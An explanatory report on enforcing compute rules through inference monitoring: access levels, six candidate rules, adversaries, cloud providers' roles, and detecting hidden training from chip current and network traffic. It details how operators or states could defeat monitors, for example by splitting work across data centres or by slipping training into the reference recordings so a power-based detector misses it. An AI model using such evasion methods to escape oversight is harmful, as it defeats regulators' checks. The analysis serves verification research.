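# Monitoring AI Inference to Enforce Rules on Compute: What Access a Monitor Needs

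## How inference works and where it can be observed

Inference is the running of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model on a request to produce an output, such as a chatbot's answer or an AI agent's code. Training is the long, earlier computation that sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Monitoring inference means watching it for breaches of a rule, such as a cap on the computing power one customer may use or a ban on serving a particular model. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the model, on chips it owns or rents. The *monitor* is the program or party that watches for breaches. There may also be a *verifier*, an outside party such as a regulator or a foreign government that will not simply take the operator's word for the evidence.

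Government rules on computing power have so far applied to training. To enforce a rule on inference, a monitor would need to see part of what happens between a customer's request and the model's output. How much it needs to see depends on the rule.

### Compute governance and the training thresholds

"Compute" means computing power, and compute governance is the use of computing power as a point of control over AI. Chips are a better point of control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, an advanced model needs a great many of them, and few organisations can pay for the data centres that house them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which AI developers often rent from a cloud provider because building one costs so much. Ownership is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI,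 a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its *AI chips* data collection that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, roughly as banks do under money-laundering law. They argued that a provider can probably use the billing data and basic hardware usage data it already holds to tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving one, and to estimate how many operations the job used. It cannot check details such as the type of training data without seeing the customer's code or data. They excluded services that sell access to a ready-made model, which is how most businesses now buy inference.

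The legal thresholds count operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk, official online text as of July 2026). The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds and amend the number. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reporting at 10^26 operations until a later administration revoked it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended such numbers as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations and risk assessments, and recommended that regulators update them and add other metrics.

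Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the old one. The revoked American threshold of 10^26 operations, by contrast, would now cover too few models. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

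Whatever the threshold, compute used after training does not count toward it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, the American order and the emerging British code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes an obligation on inference.

A rough calculation gives the size of the omission. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard approximation, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference takes about two operations per weight for each token the model reads or generates. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. In a May 2026 exercise on the supply of computing power, Epoch AI modelled an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. On the 100-billion-weight model,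 that request takes 9,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^15 operations. Five billion such requests take as many operations as the whole training run, and a service handling 500 million requests a day would reach that total in ten days without any change in its legal status. A single request is billions of times smaller than the threshold, so a legislator cannot simply apply the training threshold to inference.

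### Why inference now matters

Inference is a problem for regulators because extra computation at inference makes a model more capable without changing its weights. High volume alone would not be a problem, since millions of people asking for recipes use a lot of chips harmlessly.

A model can use more compute at inference by reasoning for longer. It generates intermediate working before its answer, and each new token can build on the working so far. The operator or customer can also use repeated sampling, which means running the same request many times and keeping the best result. If one attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. In practice attempts resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, and the method only works where someone can recognise a correct answer, for example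 by running code the model wrote. Agents are a third way to use more compute. Software runs the model in a loop, lets it call tools such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results to it for the next step.

Ansari illustrates the consequence with a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The hundredfold gap does not come from an experiment, but the argument holds if any trade of this kind exists, because a developer could then stay below a training threshold and make up the missing capability later with more compute at inference. Ansari also notes that small, efficient models increasingly run on consumer hardware. This inference has no large operator to supervise, and monitoring at data centres will miss it.

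In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth rates differ because running agents depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. These figures measure what the chips could do, and actual use may have grown faster or slower.

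### The path of one request

Suppose a software company's coding agent sends a request to a large model over the internet. The request carries a key that ties it to an account. The company selling access, either the model's developer or a cloud provider, holds the account name and payment details and can log each request's time and network address.

The request travels encrypted, so a network carrier can record its size, its timing and the addresses at both ends, but cannot read it. A gateway, the server that accepts connections to the operator's system and passes requests inward, usually decrypts it. Some operators give this job to a contractor, which can then read the traffic as well. Past the gateway, the operator's software works with readable text, even if it encrypts that text again to send it between machines. A cloud provider that only rents out the machines does not normally hold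 the keys, but it controls the hardware on which the decryption takes place.

Next the software assembles the full prompt. It may add standing instructions from the operator or the customer, earlier turns of the conversation, and documents from a search, so the model may process text quite different from what the customer typed. A monitor at the gateway would miss these additions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that the assembled prompt is usually lost when the request ends unless the operator has logged it. The software then splits the prompt into tokens and counts them.

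The chips process the prompt's tokens largely in parallel. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, using the output of the layer before it. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, one token produces about 655,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. The 9,000 tokens of the ordinary request above produce nearly 12 gigabytes, so operators let the chips overwrite the activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the contents of chip memory as the evidence that vanishes fastest, and they regard recovering it afterward as largely aspirational. Anyone who wants activations has to set up a way to capture them beforehand.

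The chips temporarily store some results of this computation for each token in a key-value cache, so they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. An agent's next request often begins with the same text as its last one, so the operator can reuse the cache. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, reports that long conversations strain the chips' own memory and force operators to move caches to ordinary memory and solid-state drives. A cache may therefore outlast the request that produced it, though operators keep it to speed up inference rather than to provide evidence.

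The model now generates its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them on the top candidates when it is low. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first candidate if the number is below 0.6, the second if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the third if it is above 0.9. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same draws. A later re-run with the same seed can therefore reproduce an output, but only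 if the model version, prompt and settings are also the same. Even then, small rounding differences between runs can change which token is picked when the choice is close, and every token after that point may differ.

The model's output may be an answer, reasoning text that the operator shows to the customer only in part or not at all, or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that asks other software to do something, such as run a test. If that software runs on the customer's own machines, the operator sees the call and any result that comes back, but not what the tool did. The result arrives in a new request, so one agent task may appear to the operator as hundreds of separate requests. Epoch AI's exercise put agents' requests at 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens.

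The last place to observe inference is the billing record. Anthropic, for example, returns separate counts of input, output, cached and reasoning tokens with each response, as Ansari documents. A party that holds the text can check such counts. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes taking token counts from the server and verifying them with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A customer cannot check the count for reasoning text that the operator withholds.

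Who ends up with the evidence depends on who runs the model and who owns the chips.

| Evidence | Operator owns the chips | Operator rents the chips | Cloud provider is itself the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw and traffic volume | Operator | Cloud provider; operator in part | Cloud provider |
| Customer's account and billing record | Operator | Operator; the cloud provider knows only the operator's own account | Cloud provider |
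| Requests and outputs | Operator and customer | Operator and customer | Cloud provider and customer |
| Activations, if anyone captures them | Operator | Operator | Cloud provider |

The table lists the developer only where it is also the operator. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud provider may receive little more than usage totals, and one that publishes its weights receives nothing.

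### Five kinds of access

A monitor can draw on five kinds of access to this process.

- *Outside signals* are measurements that involve reading no data, such as power draw and traffic volume.
- *Usage records* are stored facts about a request other than its content: account, time, model, token counts, region.
- *Text access* is sight of requests and outputs, including reasoning text and tool calls where these exist. A second model that reads and classifies this material is a text monitor.
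- *Activation access* is sight of the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes each token. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input.
- *Replay access* is the ability to re-run recorded requests and compare the results with the record.

The order runs roughly from less to more intrusive, but a monitor does not have to use every level in turn. Replay, for example, needs stored text and a copy of the weights but not activations from the original run. A probe can run inside the operator's system and pass on only a score, so that nobody reads the conversation. The operator can decide separately what a monitoring program reads and what it sends outside, and may accept a program that reads everything if it reports only a yes or a no.

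Auditors and investigators already have terms for levels of access, and these overlap with the five kinds above. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun define them, *black-box* access gives an investigator only inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside. *Grey-box* access adds deployment records, such as logs, prompts and traces of tool calls. *White-box* access also includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model.

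These terms work well for examining a model but poorly for monitoring live traffic. A black-box tester types in questions and reads the answers, which doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy. A monitor that reads the inputs and outputs of a running service also has black-box access, but it is reading what customers wrote and received. Token counts reveal far less, yet they fall under grey-box access because they are log data. An investigator with white-box access may have every weight of a model and still not know what a customer asked it yesterday. To find out whether the model produced a given output, the investigator would also need the recorded prompt, the seed, the settings and proof of which version was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves call the three terms a coarse shorthand, and they devised their scheme for investigations after an incident, when the shortest-lived evidence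 has usually gone.

Audits also happen only at intervals, while inference traffic is continuous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for outside auditors with deep access to companies' non-public information. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its surrounding software and its users change, and they want continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic assessments.

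### Measuring how well a monitor works

A monitor's *recall* is the share of breaches that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert.

Suppose a monitor scores ten requests between 0 and 1, and two of them break the rule. The breaches score 0.9 and 0.6. The innocent requests score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the alert level at 0.65, the monitor flags one of the two breaches and one of the eight innocent requests, for a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 12.5%. Lowering the alert level to 0.55 catches both breaches with no more false alarms. Lowering it to 0.45 only adds a second false alarm, which doubles the false positive rate to 25%.

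The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible alert levels. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the alert level changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen breach scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent request, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ten requests form 16 pairs of one breach and one innocent request, and the breach scores higher in 15 of them, which gives an AUC of about 0.94.

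A monitor with an AUC of 0.94 can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them break the rule, a false positive rate of 12.5% means about 125,000 false alarms a day. A rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000, or ten for every real breach. AUC covers every alert threshold, including those that would produce more alerts than any team could review, and two monitors with the same AUC can have very different recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For traffic on this scale, recall at a stated low false positive rate is more useful than AUC.

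## Stating the rule so that a monitor can check it

Nobody can measure a monitor's recall until someone has defined a breach, and policies seldom include a definition that a program could apply. "Stop deploying models that pose unmanageable risks," for example, doesn't include one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) translates such goals into claims about models, data and code. A halt on deployment becomes the claim that a given model has produced no new outputs since a given date, which a monitor can check if it can tell which model produced which output. The paper treats choosing a good technical rule as a separate, unsolved problem, since a company can comply with a limit on training operations and still release something dangerous.

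An exact claim determines what access the monitor needs. A regulator or a treaty might plausibly adopt any of the six rules below. For each rule, the least evidence is the smallest amount of information that would settle the claim, if complete and true. Whether the information is true depends on who supplies it, and therefore on who might want to break the rule.

### Six rules and the evidence each needs

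Suppose a regulator forbids any customer to use more than 10^22 operations of inference a month without a licence. At two operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights reaches that limit after 5 × 10^10 tokens. A monitor can therefore check compliance from the customer's token count and the size of the model, without reading any prompts. The rule has to specify which tokens count. If an agent sends 128,000 tokens and the operator already holds 120,000 of them in its cache, the chips process only 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A rule that counted every token would overstate the computation about 14 times. The rule also has to specify which weights count, because some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For a cap on a whole operator, a count of chips may be enough. A thousand chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations a second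 cannot exceed 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a month, so a monitor needs no usage records to check a cap above that figure.

A ban on serving certain customers depends on who the customers are and who owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule of this type that has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) described the rule's aim as stopping companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the test. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A company counts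 as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip rates at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. To apply the test, an exporter has to know who the customers are, who owns them and how much capacity they get, but not what they do with the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already required part of this information in January. Under that rule, applicants must list remote users who are located in any of eight countries and territories, or whose ultimate owners are based there.

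Another possible rule is that only approved models may run. To check compliance, a monitor must verify that every output came from weights on an approved list. This requires, at minimum, a fingerprint of the weights in use on every chip throughout the period, because evidence that an approved model ran at one time doesn't show what ran at other times. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if a single weight changes. It would therefore expose a substituted model, but it would also fail to match an approved model that had been fine-tuned (given a little extra training) or compressed to save memory. The regulator has to decide whether such modified copies need their own approval.

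To enforce a ban on training with chips declared for inference, a monitor needs only a measurement that differs between the two activities. Power draw is a candidate, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, could detect most training runs in simulated data centres from the facility's power alone. The wording of the ban must also make clear whether an operator may use the chips to generate text for training another model elsewhere. Generating that text is ordinary inference, so a power meter could not distinguish it from permitted use.

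A rule against helping with specified harms, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, is the hardest of the six to state. A monitor can't tell from token counts whether the model explained a vaccine or a pathogen, so it needs at least the content of requests and outputs. Even the full text may not show whether the rule was broken. For example, code that exploits a software flaw is useful both to an attacker and to a company testing its own security, and the facts that distinguish them may never appear in the conversation. A user can also divide one harmful project into many requests that each look innocent, so the monitor needs to see the whole task.

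A regulator can avoid part of this difficulty by regulating the procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest specifying safeguards as operations on inputs and outputs, such as filtering certain requests and checking what the model produces. Given proof of which filter ran, an outside verifier could then check that it processed every request and that the operator blocked whatever scored above a set level, without reading the conversations. However, the operator would still be complying with the rule when the filter misses a real attack.

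The last rule forbids undeclared workloads, meaning computing jobs that the operator has not reported. A sample of honest jobs cannot establish compliance, because the rule covers everything the cluster did. The verifier needs a complete record of something that every job must use, such as chip time or traffic. If declared jobs account for 70% of what the chips could have done, the operator has to show that the rest was idle time or ordinary inefficiency. For traffic, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp everything that passes through the link between a data centre and the outside world. If the verifier later asks, the operator must show that its declared workloads correspond to the recorded hashes.

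| Rule | Claim to check | Least evidence | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or report on inference compute | A customer's operations in the period stayed within the limit, or match the report | Token counts by account, and the size of the model | Usage records; for an operator-wide cap, perhaps only a chip count |
| Ban on certain customers | No listed customer, and no company it owns, received the service | Verified identity and ownership, and the capacity supplied | Usage records, with identity checks behind them |
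| Only approved models may run | Every output came from listed weights | Fingerprint of the weights on every chip for the whole period | Usage records, with proof of the weights |
| No training on inference chips | The chips never updated a model's weights | A measurement that differs between training and inference | Outside signals |
| No help with specified harms | No output gave real help with a listed harm | Content of requests and outputs across a whole task, sometimes with outside context | Text access; activation access may replace part of it |
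| No undeclared workloads | Declared jobs account for everything the cluster did | Complete record of traffic or chip time, matched to declarations | Outside signals, and replay access to test the match |

Only the rule on harms depends on what customers wrote. A verifier may still need stored text to test whether a declared job is genuine, but a program can run that test without judging the content.

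### Who might break the rule

The table assumes that the records can be trusted. Applying the monthly cap to four possible rule-breakers shows how far that assumption is safe.

An ordinary user who wants to exceed the cap can open ten accounts and stay under it in each. The monitor counts the tokens correctly but treats one person as ten. Better identity checks fix this without requiring more access to the inference itself.

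Banned users are harder to detect when a customer builds a product on the model. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that passes its users' requests to the operator. The operator sees one large account, but thousands of people use it, and any of them might be on a banned list. Only the chatbot company knows who they are, so the regulator has to require it to check their identities and send an identifier with each request.

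If the operator is the suspect, the records lose most of their value, because the operator writes them. It can undercount tokens or enter an approved model's name beside another model's output. The verifier then needs evidence that the operator does not control, such as readings from a power meter or results from re-running recorded requests. Another option is an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove which code it runs.

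A state can do everything an operator can do and more. It may tamper with the hardware that produces the proof or pressure staff, and it can build a cluster the verifier doesn't know about.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* is the most systematic attempt so far to rate tools against adversaries. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference on a four-point scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" means that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" mechanisms need two or three years of integration work, those that "require R&D" need five to ten years, and "speculative" ones exist only as concepts. The paper rates fifteen as currently deployable, including token accounting, account identification, rate limits and output filters. It rates enclave-based proof of inference as near-term because the hardware is on sale but the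 large model services do not offer the proof to their customers. Cryptographic proofs that a stated model produced a stated output still require R&D, and measuring the energy of individual requests is speculative.

These ratings show that the parts exist. To find out whom they would stop, Ansari rates each mechanism against four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner) at three levels of resources. The deployer role includes both the operator and the customer who builds on the model. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state-level deployer. Seventeen are inadequate, mostly because a state can run models on its own machines, outside the platform whose records and limits the mechanisms rely on. The other three, enclave proofs, signed tool calls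 and rate limits, keep partial value.

A fine-tuner who controls a model's weights can train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests and other safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour. A separate filter, an account limit or a suspension can stay in place if the fine-tuner doesn't also control the platform.

Ansari's evidence is limited. The readiness ratings rest on documents from four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon). Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater then rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the others. That gives a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Seven mechanisms are a very small sample, and kappa drops to 0.53 if one-step disagreements get no partial credit. The second rater did not check the 240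 adversary ratings.

The zero for states also partly reflects the choice of mechanisms. Most are features that vendors sell with their own services, and a state running its own data centre has no reason to buy them. The list omits taps on the cables between chips and re-runs of recorded work, both of which Baker and colleagues propose for use against determined states. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, of which three are technical and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. But they expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, so they roughly agree with Ansari about the present. Similarly, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation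 today but could do so after five years of serious effort.

### What a cloud provider can contribute

When an operator rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider is a second source of evidence because it keeps its own records. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for such providers.

- As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data against theft. This matters to monitoring because a thief can run stolen weights where nobody is watching.
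- As a *record keeper*, it stores high-level information about each customer's use of computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident back to a real person or company.
- As a *verifier*, it actively checks identities, activities and broad properties of the AI system, for example whether a deployed model has the licence it needs.
- As an *enforcer*, it restricts or refuses service to a customer that breaks the rules.

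The roles fit some of the six rules better than others. Record keeping helps a lot with enforcing a cap or a customer ban, but a rule on approved models needs active verification. The provider can do little about harmful content unless it sees the text, and a company that only rents out machines normally doesn't see it.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to government as a separate duty. In many cases they would have the provider keep its records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes a looser approach that American legislators have since proposed. Their bill, introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

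The arrangement is weakest where the provider and the AI company are the same firm or close partners, as is common among the largest developers, because the two sets of records would no longer be independent. The duty would still apply to such a company. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its own use as internal.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs, checking the work that an operator declares and finding the work that it does not. Each job has two parts:

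| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 1.A: the declaration is accurate | 1.B: the work, as declared, obeys the rule |
| Undeclared work | 2.A: known clusters do nothing undeclared | 2.B: no hidden clusters exist |

The division shows how little a single tool may cover. Hashing a data centre's traffic addresses 2.A, but it does not reveal whether a declared job is allowed, and it can't find a data centre without the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly leaves out both problems. A text monitor can judge the requests that reach it but cannot detect those that don't.

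Baker and colleagues argue that a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will look for that part. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of undeclared jobs, but only 30% of hidden clusters. A state that wants to cheat will build a hidden cluster, and improving other parts of the system, such as text monitors, would not raise its 30% chance of being caught. A narrower rule may need fewer parts. For example, a company that only wants to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer doesn't have to account for every chip in the country.

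Their scheme applies to large-scale use, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. By the rough arithmetic above, 2,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at 30% utilisation complete about 3 × 10^24 operations in two months, enough for 1.7 billion ordinary requests of 9,000 tokens each. They left out smaller uses partly because checking them would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and partly because verification often relies on samples and approximate measurements, whose error can hide a small breach. They concede that a frontier model might not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

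### Compute that no monitor sees

Some inference takes place where none of the five kinds of access exists. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it without an account or an outside operator. A company may also own the chips it uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud providers' records do not cover private machines and that nobody combines the records of different providers. A customer turned away by one provider can therefore split its work among several others. It can also go abroad, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments act together.

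Critics can argue that these gaps defeat the approach, because the people a government most wants to stop will be the first to use them. There is some support for this objection. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight data-centre chips. Under the earlier speed assumptions, that server could handle about 115,000 ordinary requests a day, far more than a criminal group is likely to need. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari adds that open-weight models are reaching levels of ability that used to require cloud-scale equipment. The training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks, or 27-fold in three years. Decentralised networks such as Petals can even split a single request among machines in different places.

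Defenders reply that the largest deployments still need large clusters, and the same arithmetic supports them. A service with 500 million requests a day would need about 4,300 of those servers, or 35,000 chips. The real number is probably higher, because memory limits slow the chips down. A company would find it hard to buy, power and cool that many without attracting attention. If it rents them instead, it has few possible suppliers. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer providers can host frontier AI than there are banks.

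Dividing the work takes effort, but it weakens this reply. Under the American rule of November 2026, regulators count data centres together if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single system. By Morrison Foerster's description of the test, two unconnected data centres that each supplied 8,000,000 units to Chinese companies would both stay under the threshold. Harack and colleagues assume a worse case, in which developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that verification of AI development must reach small data centres as well as large ones.

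The reply is convincing for rules about volume, such as a cap on total inference or a ban on supplying a foreign company with thousands of chips, because these can work even if many small users go unseen. It is much less convincing for a rule against specified harms, because a single conversation on one private server can break such a rule. For open-weight models on private machines, Ansari falls back on controlling the chips. That can limit how many copies of a model people run, but it does not let a monitor see what they ask the model to do.

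## Telling inference from training without reading any data

A verifier may be able to enforce a ban on training with inference chips using only outside signals, such as the chips' power draw. It can also restrict traffic between groups of chips or erase their memory at intervals. Either measure slows large-scale training but leaves inference mostly unaffected.

### Why the two activities differ

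Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. Each copy of the model processes a batch of text, then works backward through its layers to calculate how every weight should change. The result, called the gradient, contains one number for each weight. In ordinary training, the copies combine their gradients at every step because they must all start the next step with the same weights. Copies that serve customers have no comparable exchange, because each receives and returns tokens independently of the others.

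*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in network traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, the model's gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes, which a node (a group of chips that work as one unit) would have to send and receive at each training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic averages about 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, a node of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second needs only 1.4 megabytes a second, at two bytes per token. Training therefore needs nearly 190,000 times as much traffic, so the two would still be easy to tell apart if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

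They then measured the traffic on a small cluster of two nodes with two chips each. Training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second between the nodes, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which averaged about 10 kilobytes a second.

Training and inference also differ inside a single chip. The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while the speed of fetching weights from memory limits how fast it generates text. Training adds the backward calculation and the weight update, and repeats the whole sequence at regular intervals. Each of these patterns of work draws current differently.

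### Checking declared work from a chip's current

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether an outsider could use those patterns on real hardware. A coil clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current, at about 200,000 measurements a second. During that time the chip idled, trained a model, served a model or ran software unrelated to AI. The test assumes that the operator controls everything that runs on the chip but cannot touch the coil.

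The usual approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference. Kimpson recounts that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way from a chip's electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from the chips' own sensor readings. Detection fell to as low as 43% when an operator disguised training in certain ways that were not among the classifiers' examples. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with a second test that looked for each weight update.

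In Kimpson's approach, the operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records examples of that work, and a *one-class model* learns from those recordings alone. The model then scores each new stretch of current by how much it differs from the recordings. The verifier doesn't need to guess how a cheat would hide training, because anything that differs enough from the declared work will raise the score.

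The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture the rhythm of the current rather than its strength. The one-class model was an isolation forest, which makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate a window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer cuts to separate and get higher scores. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. To avoid alarms over stray windows, the monitor started an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows, taken one second apart, were over the threshold.

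This monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways the model had not seen. On the test day, Kimpson also hid episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted toward the result, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

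The false alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and served a model for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it served the model, but a period that short is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would burden a large operator, since a cluster of 35,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce about 4,000 an hour. A verifier would have to require longer runs of flagged windows or combine evidence from many chips, and Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips at once.

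The model in the experiment had 168 million weights, roughly 6,000 times fewer than a trillion-weight model, and the declared work was either serving that one model or doing nothing. A commercial operator serves many models under changing load and would have to declare far more. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson measured the 99.9% on recordings from the development period, and only the false alarms and the 188 episodes come from a day held back for testing. For the disguised run that most resembled declared work, the AUC against text generation was 0.994, but the gap between the scores was small.

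The test depends on the reference, which is the set of recordings of declared work that the verifier starts from. The verifier uses one part of it to train the model to recognize declared work and the other to set the threshold. Kimpson repeated the test with parts of the reference missing.

| Work used to teach the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
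| Reading prompts, generating text, idling | Generating text, idling | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Generating text only | Generating text only | 164 of 188 episodes began when the alarm was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text only | Generating text, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

The monitor in the second row is useless, but its constant alarms make that obvious. The monitor in the last row appears to work normally while missing hidden training, because the model scored idling as highly unusual and this raised the threshold above the scores for hidden training.

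An operator can deliberately cause the same lack of alarms by running some training during the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, detection of the hardest disguised run fell to zero. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on declared work than before, so nothing looked wrong. A verifier can check a monitor that raises few alarms by running known training on the chip and seeing whether it raises one. This test exposes the faulty monitor in the last row of the table, which flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but it misses the corrupted threshold if the known training is undisguised, because such training still scored high enough to trigger an alarm. To detect the corruption, the verifier has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as a cheating operator's would.

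Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the reference recordings, under conditions in which the operator cannot train. Inspectors would also have to come back, because with references taken from a few minutes of one day's work, the method flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The method reads no data, but it requires visits to the operator's machines and a complete list of what they do.

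An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily that it trained a model. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared software that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not show that anyone broke the agreement.

### Limiting the traffic between racks

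A current sensor only reports training. A limit on traffic slows it down whether or not anyone responds to an alert.

The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy scenarios about AI, included such limits in *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on 9 July 2026. The plan would hold back the most dangerous AI development under an international agreement, and at first would allow monitored data centres to run only inference. Data centres usually connect their racks of chips with two networks. The back-end network carries gradients during training and some large caches during inference. The front-end network carries prompts, responses and occasionally a new set of weights. Plan A would physically remove the back-end network. Inference could continue if operators rewrote their software to keep each conversation's cache within one rack.

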